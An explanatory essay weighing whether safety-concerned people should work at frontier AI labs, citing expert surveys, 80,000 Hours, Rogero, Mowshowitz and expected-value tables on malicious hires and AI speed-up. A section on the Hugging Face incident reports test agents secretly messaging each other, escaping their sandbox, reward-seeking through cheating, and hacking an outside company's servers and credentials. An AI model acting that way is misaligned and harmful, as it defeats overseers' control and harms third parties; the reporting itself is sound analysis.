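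Three of the experts raise related concerns. Expert 5 objects to "showing off really exciting capabilities" that bring other people into the field, and to making AI companies look so profitable that everyone wants to start one. This concern is about how many people join, whatever their motives. Expert 3 expects humanity to fail to stop "the most-erroneously-optimistic people" from releasing a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make one friendly. Expert 11 wants the first few major laboratories to trust one another enough to prevent many smaller ones from forming, because a small laboratory might do something foolish or rash. Expert 11 includes rash attempts to reduce existential risk among the dangers, so even a well-intentioned project could be a threat.

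None of the 11 experts mentioned malicious applicants, but this is weak evidence. 80,000 Hours asked about the effects of the work, not about who else might do it, and half of the people it asked didn't answer. Still, the experts could raise whatever they thought important, and Expert 4 alone listed six considerations, including how much time remains for alignment research and whether safety-minded staff can rise to influential positions. If any of the 11 thought malicious applicants were a major reason to take or refuse a job, this was an obvious place to say so.

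The experts disagreed about how much one person can speed up AI. Expert 8 pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about one 6,000th to the field's work. Expert 9 replied, in effect, that this average is misleading because the best researchers and engineers each produce a large amount of progress on their own. If Expert 9 is right, the people AI laboratories most want to hire have the most reason to hesitate about joining.

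*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), by 80,000 Hours, answers that "it's complicated". As a rule of thumb, with exceptions, it advises against work if one of its primary effects is to speed progress towards transformative AI. It favours jobs in safety research, governance and information security, and advises against most others, from capabilities research to marketing and fundraising, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security.

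The organisation is not persuaded by the replaceability argument, that a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. A laboratory that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next person, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it is short of talent. These points also weaken the case for taking a job to keep someone worse out, because a laboratory that is short of talent may hire that person as well.

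80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder was co-founded by Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection could make 80,000 Hours gentler on Anthropic, although it does warn readers that one of the leading laboratories could cause an existential catastrophe and that they themselves might contribute to it. When it writes about malicious people, it tends to mean those who would use AI. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), for example, it says it will keep advertising jobs in fields such as biosecurity partly because powerful AI helps "bad actors".

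### Refusing every laboratory job, or only some

Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, says several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a leading laboratory, and he always says no. He argues that the laboratories mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe. He also objects to safety research jobs there, because he thinks the companies use most of that work to improve products or to justify building larger models.

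Rogero also answers people who say that if they don't take the job, someone less concerned about safety will. He thinks they are assuming that they wouldn't advance AI any more than the other engineer would, that they would make it safer, and that they couldn't do more good elsewhere, for example in policy. He grants that the first assumption may be true but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job.

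In this argument, the other candidate for the job is an ordinary engineer. If that candidate had harmful aims, a person could do some good just by taking the job instead, even if they never made AI any safer. But they would still have to worry about speeding up AI, and about what they could have done elsewhere.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks it is reasonable to do safety work at a laboratory if you have checked that the work is genuine and won't end up advancing capabilities. He rejects taking a capabilities job to gain experience or influence. He estimates that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly push the frontier forward in dangerous ways, and he urges readers not to join them. He says they are doing a bad thing but aren't necessarily bad people.

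A capabilities researcher at Anthropic has defended the job on an online forum. The researcher thinks it reduces existential risk overall, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. At those odds, the job does more good than harm in expectation only if the benefit of being right is more than a third of the harm of being wrong. The researcher also thinks capabilities work at other laboratories is probably quite bad for the world, and adds that the world would be much safer if only evil people could end it.

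The disagreement continued in October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The following month, Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing an alignment job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind achieves nothing, because someone equally able who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. This closely resembles the argument for keeping a malicious candidate out, except that the replacement Halberstadt describes is only indifferent. He gives no evidence that people who apply for alignment jobs are usually indifferent to the dangers alignment research is meant to reduce.

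Anyone can tell themselves they are better than whoever would replace them, and a high salary makes this easier to believe. Companies can reason the same way. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September, wrote that people there understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). If every laboratory reasons like this, they all keep racing, even if no one at any of them has harmful aims.

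### Does a watchful colleague stay watchful?

Several of the experts doubted that new employees would keep their concerns. Expert 1 has noticed that people at capabilities laboratories tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that wishful thinking and conformity explain much of this. Expert 4 can imagine someone joining to learn, making friends with AI researchers and ending up convinced that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing a good argument for it. Bengio says that he too, for years, believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

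These changes of mind are mostly about the dangers of AI itself. A researcher who has stopped worrying about superintelligence may still report a colleague for copying model weights. They are more likely to overlook wrongdoing when it serves the company's goals or when the person responsible is a friend.

Rogero has three further doubts about insiders who plan to sound the alarm. Laboratories may show the most important information only to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because the company can move them away from sensitive work afterwards. And outsiders may not recognise the evidence as proof. Someone reporting a thief should face fewer of these problems, since management usually wants to catch thieves and a log of copied files is fairly clear evidence. The objections are much stronger when the suspect runs the company.

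Complaints seem to carry more weight when they come from valued employees. Expert 10 thinks the difference is large, and therefore recommends spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well. In a capabilities job, though, people who follow this advice gain the influence to restrain the laboratory by helping it to advance.

Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure from staff has a good record because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing them. In *What should you do next?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI staff whose concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments, but it tells current employees that their leverage "may disappear soon".

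Employees also need to be able to afford to leave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or cope if its shares lost their value, but he admitted that his incentives might still be distorted. One reader asked why he was taking shares at all when his job might require him to judge that a model was unsafe.

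### One job offer in numbers

Suppose a laboratory offers you a research post, and there is a 1% chance that the next candidate has harmful aims. Suppose also that a person with harmful aims in that post would have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster. By taking the post, you avert a yearly risk of 1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000. (The true figure would be slightly lower if the laboratory already employed other people with harmful aims.)

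To compare this with the effect of speeding up AI, we need to put a value on delay. Suppose one more year to prepare for very powerful AI would lower the chance of an equally bad disaster by one percentage point. A thousandth of a percentage point is then worth a thousandth of a year of delay, or about nine hours. If a year of your work brings powerful AI forward by more than that, you do more harm by speeding it up than you prevent by keeping the next candidate out.

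Nine hours is close to what an average researcher might contribute. If 1,000 people, a number that fits Mowshowitz's estimate, together produce all of a year's progress at the frontier, each contributes about nine hours of it on average. With Expert 8's figure of 6,000 researchers, the average would be about an hour and a half. Someone ten times as productive as the average member of the smaller group would contribute nearly four days.

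You speed AI up by the full nine hours only if the post would otherwise stay empty, and in that case you haven't kept anyone out. If the next candidate would have taken the job and done it 90% as well, you speed AI up by only about 53 minutes. So the more likely the laboratory is to fill the post without you, the less you can expect to speed AI up and the more likely you are to keep someone out. With these numbers, accepting does more good than harm only if that likelihood is at least 53%.

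Changing the inputs has a large effect on the result:

| Situation | Chance that the next candidate has harmful aims | Yearly chance that such an employee causes a disaster | Yearly risk averted | Speed-up that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 9 hours |
| Fewer harmful applicants | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 53 minutes |
| A post with access to model weights | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 18 days |
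| The same post with a worse pool of applicants | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 3 months |

The value of delay matters just as much. If another year of preparation lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the nine hours in the example would become nearly four days. Delay might even be harmful. 80,000 Hours notes that computing power could keep accumulating during a delay, making later progress more sudden. Expert 4 thinks an earlier arrival might leave fewer competitors building AGI at the critical time. On those views, speeding AI up might not count against the job at all.

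The comparison also assumes that the employee would cause a disaster as bad as the one that delay helps to prevent. If the employee only stole a model, and the theft did a hundredth as much damage, a speed-up of about five minutes would cancel the benefit.

Careless replacements could matter more than malicious ones. Suppose half of the likely replacements are indifferent to catastrophic risk, as Halberstadt fears, and each of them has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a disaster through neglect. Taking the job would then avert a 0.005% yearly risk, five times the figure for harmful aims. A malicious employee would have to be 50 times as dangerous as an indifferent one for the two risks to be equal.

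A new employee could also do more good by watching colleagues than by keeping the next candidate out of the job. The laboratory in the earlier example employs ten people with harmful aims, and its total yearly risk is about 1%. An alert colleague who cut that risk by a hundredth would lower it by 0.01 percentage points, ten times as much as keeping the next candidate out would. That is a lot to expect of one person among thousands, but it might be realistic for someone who controls access to the weights.

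Finally, the lab job has to be better than the alternatives. If 1,000 people working on safety outside the labs together lower the risk by one percentage point a year, each lowers it by an average of 0.001 points. An average safety job outside the labs would then do as much good as keeping the next candidate out of the lab, without speeding up AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known security failure at an AI laboratory in 2026 did not require a malicious employee. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

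OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The company had relaxed some of the usual safeguards but intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that stored software packages, and found a way to reach the internet through it.

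On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online. Over the next few days, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers while looking for material that would help them pass the test. They took control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the agents already had the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

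OpenAI says no human directed these actions, and Fortune (2026) reported its earlier statement that the models had acted without malicious intent. The company has an interest in how people judge the incident. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore little help in judging what OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before.

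OpenAI's own report is fairly critical of that period. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but the people on call decided the test didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. The leaders of that response didn't know how the agents had been communicating. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

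A conscientious employee might have prevented the attack by connecting what colleagues saw in May with the alert in June, without having to identify anyone with harmful aims. Placing such a person at a laboratory can therefore do good even if nobody malicious ever applies. But the attack happened even though OpenAI already employed people who noticed parts of the problem.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Three companies have therefore disclosed such intrusions, while no laboratory has had a proven case of an employee with harmful aims. We can't turn these counts into probabilities of disaster, since none of the intrusions was catastrophic and a careful malicious employee might escape notice. But they are a reason for someone choosing a job in 2026 to ask first how the laboratory trains, tests and contains its models.

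The two dangers can also combine. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An employee who wanted to steal something that week might have used the same weaknesses, and investigators might have blamed the agents.

### Posts where the risk deserves more weight

The recruitment risk matters most in jobs with unusual access or authority. In the table, taking a job with access to model weights averts 50 times as much risk as taking an ordinary research job. Security jobs are the clearest case, because a good security engineer keeps a harmful person out of a sensitive position, makes theft harder for everyone else and adds little to the speed of AI progress. 80,000 Hours thinks securing powerful systems is probably beneficial however responsible the company is. That view may be too generous if the danger comes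 from the company's leaders, since good security would also protect their monopoly on the technology.

A senior capabilities job is harder to judge. Someone with harmful aims could do great damage in it, but a talented person with good intentions might bring powerful AI forward by more than 18 days, which would outweigh the benefit of keeping the harmful person out. Expert 4 would favour taking a very senior capabilities job to push for work on existential risk, but would oppose taking a junior one for the same purpose, presumably because junior staff have less influence.

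Distrust of a laboratory's leaders is a reason to refuse a job there. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the head of a laboratory would use AGI to seize power, and your work raises that laboratory's chance of building AGI first by 0.1 percentage points. Your work then adds 0.005 percentage points to the risk of a seizure of power, five times what you avert in a year by keeping the next candidate out of an ordinary job. If the laboratory most likely to build AGI first would otherwise be a rival whose leader has a 3% chance of doing the same, you add only 0.002 points, and if that leader's chance is 8%, you reduce the risk.

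Applicants can't measure such chances, but they can look for evidence that would be hard to fake. 80,000 Hours recommends judging a company by its large investments and corporate deals more than by its statements. It also warns that asking employees gives a biased picture, because they tend to believe in their company's decisions, or they wouldn't work there. Applicants would also do well to find out who hears complaints about the chief executive and whether that person could act on them.

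Weak security at a laboratory strengthens both the case for working there and the case against. If one person can copy the model weights unnoticed, keeping out a harmful candidate or improving the controls does more good. But a capabilities researcher's work there may also benefit whoever steals the results. This favours taking a security job at such a laboratory over doing research there.

A well-meaning person is most likely to increase the recruitment risk by working in publicity. Expert 1 thinks fundraising and promoting a laboratory's results are likely to be bad unless the applicant really supports the company and shares its views on safety. Suppose a campaign brings 100 extra researchers into growing laboratories, 0.5% of them have harmful aims, and each of those has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. The campaign would add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, and a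 press officer responsible for a tenth of its effect would add 0.005 percentage points.

The well-meaning recruits would still do more damage than the few with harmful aims. If each average researcher brings powerful AI forward by about nine hours a year, 100 of them would bring it forward by about 36 days a year. That would add 0.1 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the few with harmful aims would add.

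Organisations that warn the public about AI need publicists too. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, 80,000 Hours' co-founder Benjamin Todd called communications a "huge bottleneck" in work on AI risk. Someone who takes such a job may also attract a few people to capabilities research, but they can limit this by choosing what to emphasise, as Karnofsky tried to do.
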